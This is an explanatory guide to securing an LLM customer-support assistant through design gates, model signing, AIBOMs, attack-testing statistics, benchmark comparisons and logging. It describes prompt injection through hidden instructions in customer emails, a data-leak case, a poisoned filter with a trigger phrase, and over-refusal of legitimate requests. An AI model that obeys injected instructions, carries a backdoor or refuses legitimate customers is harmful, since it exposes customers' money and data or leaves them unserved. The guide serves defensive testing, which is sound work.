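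Now suppose the refund tool runs on the retailer's own server and enforces two rules. It refuses any refund that would bring the total refunded on an order above $100, and it sends money only to the card that paid for the order. The limit has to apply to the total because an attacker could otherwise split a $300 refund into three. The same ten successes would cost the retailer at most $1,000, and the attacker would receive nothing unless they had placed the orders. Adding the ownership check from the register would block a stranger's request.

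The rules in code also keep working when the provider changes the model, whereas the figure of one in 200 might not hold. They are easier to test, since the team can call the refund tool directly with forbidden requests, without involving the model. This is a practical way to follow David C's advice to assume that the attacker already controls the tools.

Code cannot determine whether a customer's shoes arrived damaged, so the retailer still has to test how the model applies the refund rules. A bug in the code can also make the limits fail. The team should enforce in code the rules it can state exactly, then use attack tests for the rest.

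### Design review

The first gate comes before anyone writes the refund tool. Its evidence is the data flow diagram, the threat register and the proposed controls. Booth and colleagues recommend automated checks and a review by a qualified person who took no part in the design. To pass this gate, the design might need an owner, a control and a test for every threat, and a permission check before any tool acts on the model's output.

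It seems to be common for agents to lack a permission check between the model and its tools. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a scan of a representative agent that passed model output straight to tools that could run commands, change files, query a database and send messages to outside systems. A successful prompt injection would have let the attacker do all of these things. Leath and Huang report the same gap in most of the agents they have scanned, and blame frameworks that make it easy to connect a model to tools but don't supply permission checks by default.

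At the retailer, the reviewer might notice that the proposed refund tool accepts a bank account number from the model. Removing that field takes a few minutes at the design stage but could take weeks once other software depends on it. The reviewer should also consider Booth and colleagues' suggestion that no model make significant security decisions without a person involved. The head of customer service should decide whether a $100 refund is significant, because that department bears the losses.

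### Intake of models and data

An intake gate applies to any model, dataset or package from outside. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the integrity, origin and security of these components, then scanning and testing them before use. A model's file format also matters, because some formats can carry malicious code that runs when an application loads the model.

The retailer has no file to check for its main model, so its evidence is the contract and the model's version identifier. But suppose the retailer also wants to download a small open model that flags suspicious emails before the assistant reads them. This filter would run on the retailer's servers, so the intake gate could check its files and catch a copy that someone had altered on a download site.

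Data needs the same treatment. If an employee wants to add a collection of past refund decisions to the prompt as examples, the team should find out who compiled it and whether outsiders could have written any of it. Booth and colleagues advise recording which data has no known origin, so that the person who approves it at least knows about the gap.

### What a signature and an AIBOM can prove

Model signing detects changes to a model's files. It relies on cryptographic hashes, short values that software calculates from a file and that change if the file changes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the first step, making a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file in the model. The developer then signs the manifest. To verify the model, software checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed ones, according to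 the documentation for the signing tool *model-signing 1.1.1*.

Anyone verifying a model's signature has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can validly sign a malicious model under their own name. The example verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the tool, therefore includes the signer's claimed identity and the service that confirms it. The tool can also record each signing in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. A developer who watches the log could notice if someone else signed in their name.

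If the email filter passes this check, the retailer learns that a known developer signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. The check can't detect a change made between training and signing, because the developer would have signed the changed files. The tool's documentation therefore slightly overstates the result when it says the check shows that nobody has tampered with the model after training.

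More importantly, a correctly signed model may still be poisoned. An attacker might plant examples in the training data so that the filter learns to approve any email containing a certain odd phrase. The developer, unaware of this, sees that the filter works well on ordinary emails and signs it. The retailer's check then passes because the signature is valid. Attack tests probably won't find the problem either, unless one happens to include the phrase. This is another reason for the limits in the refund tool, which would still apply if the filter let a hostile email through.

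OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, plans to add training data sources to its signature format. That would help people trace a model's origins, but a signed list of sources would show only that the signer vouched for the list. Customers of a hosted model would also like to know which model produced a particular answer, and signing the model's files does not show this. Sharif states in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs individual outputs to tie them to a model version and its training data.

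An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software components in an application, with their origins. The support assistant's AIBOM might include the following:

| Component | Version | Supplier | What the retailer knows about its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The fixed version in the contract | Model provider | The provider's description; the training data is undisclosed |
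| Email filter | 2.1 | Open-source developer | Valid signature; the developer lists some of the training data |
| PDF reader package | 5.4.2 | Public repository | The fingerprint matches the approved version |
| Prompt with refund rules | 37 | The retailer | Complete history of edits |

The list is most useful when someone announces a flaw in version 5.4.2 of the PDF reader, because the retailer can search its AIBOMs and find every affected application in minutes. According to SC Media, OWASP's advice on securing agents includes AIBOMs, signed manifests, lists of approved components and a way to revoke compromised tools quickly.

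However, an AIBOM is only a set of claims. Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for recording a model's lineage, do not provide cryptographic proof of it. The retailer can find missing entries by comparing the listed packages with those its pipeline actually installed, but it has no comparable way to check the model provider's claims about training data.

### Build

The build gate runs each time a developer proposes a change to the code. Its evidence includes the fixed-answer tests, the package fingerprints and the comparison with the AIBOM. For T4, the threat of a compromised package, it would catch a version of the PDF reader whose contents no longer match the approved fingerprint.

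A team can also repeat part of its threat modelling here. Leath and Huang built a scanner, TITO, that looks for threats in an agent's source code and rejects a proposed change if it finds one at or above a chosen severity. On their representative agent, it took about three seconds to find 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. It can also compare a change with the existing code and report only the threats that the change adds or alters. A developer who gives the agent a new tool then sees what risk the tool adds without rereading the old findings.

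The comparison matters because Leath and Huang write that every agent with access to tools has critical findings, so a gate that failed any agent with a critical finding would presumably fail them all. But a gate that considers only new threats lets the old ones pass every time, so the retailer would need to put the results of the first full scan in its threat register and deal with them there. Leath and Huang are describing their own product, and they don't report how many of its findings were wrong or how many threats it missed. Since the product reads source code, it would not detect that the provider had changed the model.

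### Attack testing before release

Once the parts work together, the team attacks the whole assistant in a test environment with invented customers and a dummy payment account. The evidence is the attack success rate for each threat and a record of the attempts. The threshold is a limit the retailer set before seeing the results.

The support assistant's test should count an attack as successful whenever the attacker reaches the goal, however polite the reply. OWASP's (2025) announcement of a top ten for agents cites EchoLeak, a case in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data silently. A tester who read only the assistant's replies might miss such a leak, so the test should record every tool call and every outgoing message. This gate could catch an email that gets a normal answer about delivery times while the assistant also requests a refund in the background.

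### Deployment settings

An application can pass all its tests and then go live with different settings. The evidence for this gate is a comparison of the live settings with an approved baseline. Booth and colleagues recommend defining a baseline for every setting that affects security. For the support assistant, the baseline would cover the refund limit, each tool's permissions, the model version and the activity log.

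A typical failure would be a refund limit of $100 in the test environment and $1,000 in the live one, because somebody raised the live limit for a sale and forgot to change it back. Reading the settings file might reveal the mistake, but a more direct check is to request a $101 refund on a dummy order in the live system and confirm that the tool refuses it.

### Approval of later changes

After release, the retailer will edit the prompt, add tools and connect new data. Each change should go back through the gates it affects, with new results for the changed application as evidence. For example, if the retailer lets the assistant read product reviews, strangers can hide instructions in them, and repeating the T1 tests with hostile reviews could reveal that the assistant follows those instructions.

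The gate for T3, a change to the provider's model, may have to run after the change is live. In a translated copy of OWASP's verification standard, the chapter *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* requires a new security evaluation when the provider's model, version or routing changes, before the application continues with high-risk work. Wording and numbering can change between versions, so a team should take the text from the released edition.

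A gate of this kind cannot stop the provider, but it can stop the assistant from using the refund tool until the tests pass. Booth and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version, and being ready to carry on by other means. At the retailer, an employee would issue the refunds instead. A fixed model version makes this easier because the retailer can test a new version before switching to it. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of NIST's general framework, adds a practice on reliable updates. In its summary of the practice, NIST states a preference for letting customers control updates to their software.

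### Where the criteria can come from

The retailer can base some of its criteria on the three catalogues below. All three contain controls that a team can turn into gates, but some catalogues leave more of that work to the team than others.

| | OWASP | RAND | Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) | *Securing the AI Lifecycle* | NIST SP 800-218A |
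| Version | 1.0, with 1.01 in development | 2026 | Final, July 2024 |
| Organised by | 12 subjects and three levels of assurance | Stage of the lifecycle | Development practice and priority |
| Example | v1.0-C9.4.3: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." | E.DCIV-1: "Verify model code and test datasets for tampering during testing" | PW.8.2.R2: "Retest AI models when they are retrained or new data sources are added." |

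AISVS is the closest to a list of gate criteria. OWASP intends all 191 requirements to be testable and recommends at least the second of the three levels for most production systems. The support assistant belongs at that level because it deals with customers and their personal data. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's summary for the security consultancy LRQA, mentions requirements for human approval of high-impact actions, authorisation for each tool, and a kill switch. All three would be useful for the refund tool.

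Even so, the team has to set some of the specific requirements itself. An agent whose credentials change every ten years would meet the example in the table, because ten years is a defined schedule. The retailer might choose 30 days, and the pipeline could then reject a release if the assistant's credentials are older than that.

RAND, an American research organisation, published its catalogue of controls as part of *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which is for organisations that use AI. The guide is not meant to replace compliance frameworks. The catalogue lists the threats each control addresses and explains why the control matters, which helps a team choose what to do first. In the example in the table, someone removes the most difficult emails from the attack test, deliberately or by accident, and the next version passes more easily.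 To prevent this, the pipeline can check the fingerprint of the test set before each run.

SP 800-218A covers how an organisation develops software. Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point for planning and say explicitly that it is not a checklist. The example works well as a trigger, but the team still has to choose the test and the threshold. SP 800-218A extends version 1.1 of NIST's general framework. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 and planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, so a team should check which version its criteria refer to.

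When combining the catalogues, it is safer to match threats by name than by number, because the numbering in OWASP's top ten for language models can change between editions. RAND and Booth and colleagues both refer to an older edition, in which number three is training data poisoning. In the edition that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used for their comparison, number three is the supply chain. OWASP (2026) announced another edition in September 2026, along with a new Agent Control Standard.

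AISVS seems the best place for the retailer to find fixed-answer checks. The retailer could use RAND's table to look for gaps and SP 800-218A to guide the process around the checks. None of the three examples includes a number, so the retailer has to set its own limits whichever catalogue it uses.

### The support assistant's gates

The four threats in the register lead to seven gates. T1 and T4 need more than one because no single check covers them.

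| Threat and gate | Trigger | Evidence | Threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, build | A change to the refund tool | Direct calls to the tool with other people's orders, totals over $100 and different payees, plus some permitted refunds | The tool refuses every forbidden refund and allows every permitted one | Pipeline |
| T1, attack testing | A change to the prompt, the model, a tool or a data source | Attack success rate for emails with hidden instructions, including emails from genuine customers about their own orders | The rate is below the limit set in advance | Pipeline; the head of customer service decides on waivers |
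| T1, deployment | Every deployment | A request for $101 on a dummy order in the live system | The tool refuses | Pipeline |
| T2, build | A change to the lookup tool, the email reader or the way replies go out | Requests for other customers' orders from genuine and forged addresses | No order reaches anyone but its owner | Pipeline |
| T3, later changes | A notice from the provider, or a new model identifier in the log | T1 and T2 results for the new model | The same thresholds as before release | Assistant engineering lead; the refund tool stays off until then |
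| T4, intake and build | A new or updated package | Approved version, fingerprint and AIBOM entry | All three match | Pipeline; the platform security lead approves new versions |
| T4, deployment | Every deployment | An attempt to issue a refund from the email reader | The attempt fails | Pipeline |

The pipeline makes most of these decisions because most of the checks have fixed answers, partly as a result of the design. If the refund limit existed only in the prompt, the first and third rows would also need an attack success rate, and the retailer would have to decide how many oversized refunds to tolerate.

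The T4 row does not fully cover some entries in the AIBOM. The language model has no fingerprint that the retailer can check, so it comes under T3. The email filter can pass the T4 checks and still be poisoned, so the T1 attack tests should include some runs with the filter switched off. If the other controls work, the refund tool will still reject forbidden requests in those runs.

### A waiver that expires

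Eventually a change will fail a gate at a bad time. Suppose the provider retires the assistant's fixed model version at the end of November 2026. The replacement passes every fixed-answer check, but genuine customers can talk it into undeserved refunds on their own orders more often than the T1 limit allows. Switching off automatic refunds in the busiest weeks of the year would leave thousands of customers waiting. The head of customer service might sign this waiver.

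| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failed gate | T1, attack testing: the success rate for genuine customers is above the limit |
| Owner | The refund tool lead, who has to correct the problem |
| Approved by | The head of customer service |
| Reason | The old model version is no longer available, and employees cannot process all refunds by hand in December |
| Compensating control | Code lowers the limit from $100 to $25 per order and stops automatic refunds once they reach $500 in a day; an employee handles the rest |
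| Start and expiry | From the start of 30 November to the end of 13 December 2026 |
| At expiry | The refund tool switches off unless the new version has passed |

The compensating control, a temporary measure that makes up for the failed one, is also in code. Unlike a promise to watch refunds closely, it lets the head of customer service see the most the decision might cost. The waiver lasts 14 days, so at $500 a day the assistant could pay out at most $7,000 in undeserved refunds.

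Booth and colleagues want organisations to justify any security requirement they relax or waive, and BSIMM15 warns that granting exceptions without due consideration defeats the purpose of the check. A written reason helps, but people get used to renewing waivers. The retailer could require new test results and a new signature for any extension, and refuse waivers for certain gates. T2 is a good candidate because a daily spending limit doesn't protect a customer whose address has been disclosed to a stranger.

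Practitioners disagree about how often a gate should block a release, given the delays this causes. The same question comes up when the exception expires, by which time the reason for it may have gone. The pipeline has to enforce the expiry date because everyone involved will be busy with something else by mid-December. If the new version still fails on the 13th, the refund tool switches off that night and employees issue the refunds until the new version passes.

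## How many tests are enough when the system's behaviour varies?

Most of the retailer's gates give the same result every time because ordinary code enforces the rule. T2 is the threat that a reply discloses another customer's order, and the lookup tool either returns that order or refuses. Suppose the retailer adds past email exchanges to the prompt as examples of good replies. Software first removes names, addresses and order numbers, but it misses a few. Other customers' details can then bypass the lookup tool and reach the model, which may or may not repeat them in a draft. An employee reads each draft before it goes out but may not notice that an address belongs to another customer.

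Invented examples would avoid the problem. If the retailer insists on real ones, the T2 gate needs an attack success rate as well as its fixed-answer checks.

### What to state with the rate

An attack success rate means little unless the team also states who was attacking, what they wanted and how many attempts they had. The description for T2 might look like this:

| Condition | In the T2 test |
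|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A draft that contains another customer's name, address or order details |
| Attacker's knowledge | The attacker has an account and has read several of the assistant's replies, but has not seen the prompt |
| Attempts allowed | One email per run, with no chance to read the draft and try again |
| Tools enabled | Order lookup and refunds, with the same permissions as in the live system |
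| Version | The model version, the prompt version and whether the email filter is on |
| Judging | Software searches each draft for details planted in the past exchanges, and a person checks whatever it flags |

Changing one row can change the rate greatly. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Safeguards can matter just as much. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a browser agent, 31.5% of attempts succeeded with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on.

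The number of attempts probably causes the most confusion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates are the share of goals that an attacker reached, in however many attempts, and not the share of attempts that worked. One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse). The study reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the older method generated only one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 attempts. The two rates therefore don't show which method is better.

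Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a model 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a setting that made its output highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for the same model and requests, but they took only one response per request and used a different judge of success. The retailer can avoid this confusion by reporting both the success rate per attempt and the share of goals reached within a stated number of attempts.

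### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the team sends 300 attack emails and no draft discloses anything. The true disclosure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the probability of seeing no disclosures in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, a figure called the 95% upper bound.

For n clean runs, the bound is the rate p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This is close to 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean runs. One success in 300 runs raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 runs with no more than one success to get it back to 1%.

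Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. If the retailer accepted only ten emails from each account, the chance would fall to just under 10% for an attacker with one account, but the attacker could raise it by opening more.

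A gate that requires no success in 300 runs will sometimes pass a bad version and sometimes block a good one.

| True rate per attempt | Chance that the version passes the gate | Chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 87% |

Suppose the retailer accepts a rate of up to 0.3%. A version with a true rate of 0.5% should fail but passes 22% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.2% should pass but fails 45% of the time. Requiring 3,000 clean runs would almost eliminate the first error, but the version at 0.2% would then fail nearly every time.

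To reduce both errors, the team needs more runs and a rule that permits some successes. With a limit of ten successes in 3,000 runs, the version at 0.2% would fail about 4% of the time and the version at 0.5% would pass about 12% of the time. Such a rule could suit the part of T1 in which genuine customers talk the assistant into undeserved refunds, since each refund is capped. It is harder to defend for T2, because each success would put a stranger's details in a draft. The team should find out how those details got there even if the version passes.

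The team also has to decide beforehand what happens after a version fails the gate. If the team can run the same gate again, a version with a true rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of passing at least once in three tries. The team should either change the application before testing again or pool the results of both tests.

### Why repeats are worth less than new attacks

Computing time for 3,000 runs may be cheap, but writing 3,000 different attack emails takes a lot of work. Testers can instead write 30 and send each one many times. The repeats help to catch an email that works only occasionally, but they are not independent tests.

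In an extreme case, 1% of possible attack emails work every time and the other 99% never work. A team that tests 300 different emails then has a 95% chance of including at least one that works. If the team instead sends 30 different emails ten times each, the chance is only 26%, because the 270 repeat runs give the same results as the first 30.

Real attacks are usually less extreme. Statisticians describe the similarity between repeats with a correlation, which is 0 if repeats are as independent as new attacks and 1 if every repeat gives the same result as the first run. A common approximation divides the total number of runs by 1 + (repeats per attack − 1) × correlation. For 30 attacks run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5, this gives

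300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent runs.

If all 300 runs are clean, the upper bound is therefore about 5%, not 1%. Running 100 attacks three times each, with the same correlation, would be equivalent to 150 independent runs and would lower the bound to about 2%.

The team cannot estimate the correlation from a test in which every attack failed, because the results don't vary. It can use results from an earlier version of the system that some of the attacks defeated, or assume a high correlation to be safe. It should also be wary of attacks that differ only in wording, because it may learn little more from 300 emails that a language model paraphrased from one idea than from one email sent 300 times.

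Published results show the same effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some targets failed within a few attempts while others resisted almost every time.

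The formula for independent attempts can therefore exaggerate the danger when an attacker keeps trying the same thing. A low average success rate for one attempt can also hide large differences between requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of a model's output, the average rate for one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose with the randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of working to a small chance. If the retailer expects attackers to send 50 emails each, it should test 50 attempts directly rather than extrapolate from the rate for one.

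### When the judge is wrong

A person or a program has to check whether each of 300 drafts discloses another customer's order. For T2, ordinary code can do much of this. The customers in the test environment are invented, so the team can give each one a unique address and order number and search every draft for them. A search would miss a draft that says a neighbour two doors down bought the same boots, so the team might also use a language model as a judge.

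A judge can miss real disclosures and flag harmless drafts. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the average result:

observed rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of harmless outputs flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose the judge catches 80% of real disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless drafts. At a true rate of 0.5%, the observed rate will average 1.4% (0.4% + 1.0%), and most of the flagged drafts will be harmless. Even a version that never discloses would produce about three false alarms in 300 runs, and would have a 95% chance of failing a rule that allows no successes. A person therefore has to check each flagged draft before the pipeline counts it.

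Missed disclosures are harder to notice because nobody looks at drafts the judge has passed. The team can measure how often the judge misses them by giving it 100 drafts that contain known disclosures, some paraphrased. If the judge catches 80, then finding no disclosures in 300 independent runs supports an upper bound of about 1.25% on the disclosure rate, instead of 1%.

The judge's errors may also change with the model. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the observed rates average 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. When the retailer's provider replaces the model,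 the team should therefore check the judge again before trusting a comparison of the two versions.

A test can also go wrong before the judge sees anything, if some of the attacks don't ask for anything forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for advice on dating apps in a set of supposedly harmful prompts. Of ten prompts about political activities, they thought a model would clearly break the relevant policy by complying with only one. At the retailer, a customer might ask whether a present has reached her sister. Naming the sister in the reply would not be a disclosure, because the customer entered the name herself.

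### Legitimate requests that the assistant refuses

Like the refund tool, the assistant could pass every attack test by refusing everything. The retailer therefore needs a separate test, with its own threshold, for legitimate requests that the assistant refuses.

Some of these requests should look suspicious. "Please ignore my last email" is a normal customer request that resembles a prompt injection. A customer may also quote a long exchange with the retailer, ask about a gift going to someone else's address, or write on behalf of an elderly parent. The assistant should answer the emails with the quoted exchange and the gift question, and perhaps pass the one about the parent to an employee, so the team has to write down the correct result for each email before the test.

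Anthropic reports a trade-off of this kind for Claude Sonnet 5. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more legitimate ones. The trade-off can be avoided, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and is also more helpful on legitimate ones.

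If the assistant wrongly refuses 6 of 300 typical customer emails, the observed rate is 2% and the upper bound is just under 4%. A retailer that receives 5,000 emails a month should then expect to turn away about 100 customers, and possibly nearly 200. This estimate requires a random sample of real emails. A set of awkward cases is better for finding faults, but it will exaggerate how often customers meet them. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates from its tests of challenging conversations do not represent average use.

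### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The 95% bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker can read the assistant's replies, abandon what fails and improve what nearly worked. Such an attacker may succeed much more often than the 300 emails the team wrote in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger, adaptive attacks got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

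A fixed test set also becomes easier to pass over time. Each time an attack works, someone edits the prompt or adds a filter until that attack fails. After a few months, the assistant may pass because the team has blocked those 300 emails one by one, and a new attack could still work.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with both a fixed jailbreak set and an adaptive test. The fixed set consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that those earlier models naturally score worse on it, so part of Astra's lead may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. To check whether the improvement extends beyond familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. In the adaptive test, attackers respond to the model's answers and change strategy over several turns. When attackers are allowed n attempts,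 the model passes only if all n fail.

The attacker's skill affects the result too. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, found successful prompt injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. If OpenAI had used only the human testers, the same model would have looked much safer.

The retailer still needs its fixed set, because sending identical attacks to two versions is the simplest way to see whether a change made things worse. It could add a second set of attacks that the people who edit the prompt never see. Before each major release, it could also give a skilled tester, with or without an automated attacker, a fixed allowance, such as two days and 500 emails.

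The formula for the upper bound doesn't apply to the skilled tester's results, because the tester chooses each email based on the last reply. If the tester fails, the team can report only that this person, with this knowledge and budget, did not obtain another customer's details. If the tester succeeds, the version fails the gate and the team adds the successful email to the fixed set.

### Published results for prompt injection

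Model developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The relevant results for the support assistant are those for indirect prompt injection, since results for direct attacks by the user can look much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content.

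Two system cards from 2026 use attacks connected with Gray Swan. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra covers the same three areas with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in the year. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled. The Anthropic figures below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes the card.

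| Model | Anthropic's card: success within 15 attempts | OpenAI's card: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Not reported |

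Readers can reasonably compare figures within a column. On Anthropic's benchmark, attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. On OpenAI's, they succeeded about a third as often against Astra as against Sol.

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not comparable, because the attacks differ. Sol appears in both columns, and its two rates are seven percentage points apart. Scaling Astra's result by the ratio between Sol's rates would give about 6% on Anthropic's benchmark, but this assumes that OpenAI's attacks are harder by the same proportion for every model, and neither card gives a reason to believe that.

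Results from the same developer can also be on different scales. TechFeed reports that Anthropic's benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score, so Opus 5's rate should not be compared with rates on the older test. In OpenAI's card, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own automated tests, but the attack success rate in the Gray Swan tests was 8.5%. Part of the difference is that the first figure is for single queries and the second allows 15 attempts. But 15 independent attempts with a 0.21% chance of success each would give a rate of only about 3%, so the Gray Swan attacks were probably also harder to resist.

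Opus 5 did best as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the result would support an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds. That is a good result, but it doesn't rule out one success in every 50 scenarios, and an attacker could use methods the test did not include.

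A retailer choosing between models would do better with results from one independent tester. Gray Swan has launched a public tracker, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two Gemini models are too close for the difference to decide a purchase, but Nemotron's much higher rate is a good reason to prefer either of them for an application that reads strangers' emails.

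The winning model would still have to pass the retailer's own tests, because the published scenarios do not include a prompt full of past customer emails, and someone trying to get a neighbour's address can write more than 15 times.

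## What has to continue after the application is released?

After release, the retailer needs to be able to see what the assistant does, stop it quickly, and notice when an old test result no longer applies. Microsoft's guidance for developers recommends monitoring an application's behaviour and planning how to respond when a prompt injection succeeds.

### What to log

The log needs enough detail for an engineer to reconstruct a single past decision. Suppose a customer complains that somebody else received the refund for her order. The decision may be several weeks old, and the team may have edited the prompt four times since then.

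| What to record | For the support assistant | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The email, its attachments and the result of the sender check | Whether the email contained hidden instructions |
| Retrieved documents | The orders and past exchanges that the coordinator added to the prompt | What the model was able to disclose |
| Tool calls | Each lookup and refund request, the details the model supplied and the tool's answer, including refusals | What the assistant did or tried to do |
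| Permissions used | The credential behind each call | Whether a tool acted outside its role |
| Versions | The model, prompt and email filter | Which test results apply |
| Outcome | The draft, the employee's changes and the address that received the reply | Whether a person caught the error |

One case number should link all the entries for an email. The coordinator should record the model version identifier that the provider returns with each answer, because it may differ from the one the retailer requested.

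Ordinary code should write the log, because a model's own summary of its actions may describe a refund that never happened or leave out one that did. The assistant's credentials should let it add entries but not change or delete them.

### Limiting the privacy risk of the logs

A complete log holds a second copy of customers' names, addresses and complaints, and often more people have access to it than to the order database. Anyone who broke into the log could get everything T2 is meant to protect without using the assistant.

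The retailer can record an order number instead of the order's contents, leave out card numbers and passwords, and replace each customer's name with a code whose key it stores elsewhere. These measures don't work well on the text of emails, because personal details can appear anywhere in it. The email text and the drafts should therefore be kept in a separate store that fewer people can read and that records who opens what.

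Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder, because deletion protects customers but also destroys evidence. In the OpenAI incident discussed below, agents first wrote an unexpected file to an internal server on 20 April 2026. The alert that exposed the intrusion came on 19 July, 90 days later. A company that deleted all its logs after 30 days could not have traced how the intrusion began. The retailer might keep email text for 30 days and records of versions, tool calls and permissions for a year, and suspend deletion for any case under investigation.

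### What should raise an alert

The most useful alerts are for events that should never happen. For example, a refund above $100 in the payment company's records means something has bypassed the refund tool, and a single one justifies waking somebody up. Other signals are useful only when tracked as trends.

| Threat | Alert on a single event | Watch for a trend |
|---|---|---|
| T1, undeserved refunds | The payment company's records contain a refund that is missing from the log | Refund requests that the tool rejects each day |
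| T2, disclosure | Someone looks up an invented order that no real customer would ask about | Lookups per customer account |
| T3, model change | The provider returns a model identifier that the team has not approved | Results of a small attack test that runs every night |
| T4, compromised package | The email reader calls the refund tool, or a tool contacts an unknown server | The amount of data each tool sends out |

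The invented order is a tripwire, and OpenAI is adding similar decoys to its research systems. The nightly test covers changes the provider makes without changing the identifier.

The team has to choose a threshold for trend alerts. If the refund tool rejects six requests on an average day and the number varies at random, an alert at ten will go off on about 30 days a year when nothing is wrong. An alert at 13 will go off on about three. The higher threshold is probably better, because people stop investigating carefully after enough false alarms. But at that threshold, an attacker who added two rejected requests a day would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the single-event alerts have to catch patient attackers.

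Attempts to manipulate the model can also raise alerts. TechInformed reports that Microsoft divides these into direct attempts to override the rules, attempts to extract whole files or datasets, and instructions hidden in documents or emails. Microsoft (2025) sends alerts from its injection classifier to the same console as other security alerts, so staff can connect a suspicious email with, say, an unusual login. Such classifiers make mistakes, so the retailer might only log a flagged email, but pass it to a person if a refund request follows.

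### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged release, a new version serves a small share of users before it serves everyone. The retailer could first have the new version write unsent drafts alongside the old version's. It could then move 5% of customers to the new version, then 20%, then the rest, with written conditions for each step. It should assign customers by account, so that nobody gets answers from both versions in one conversation.

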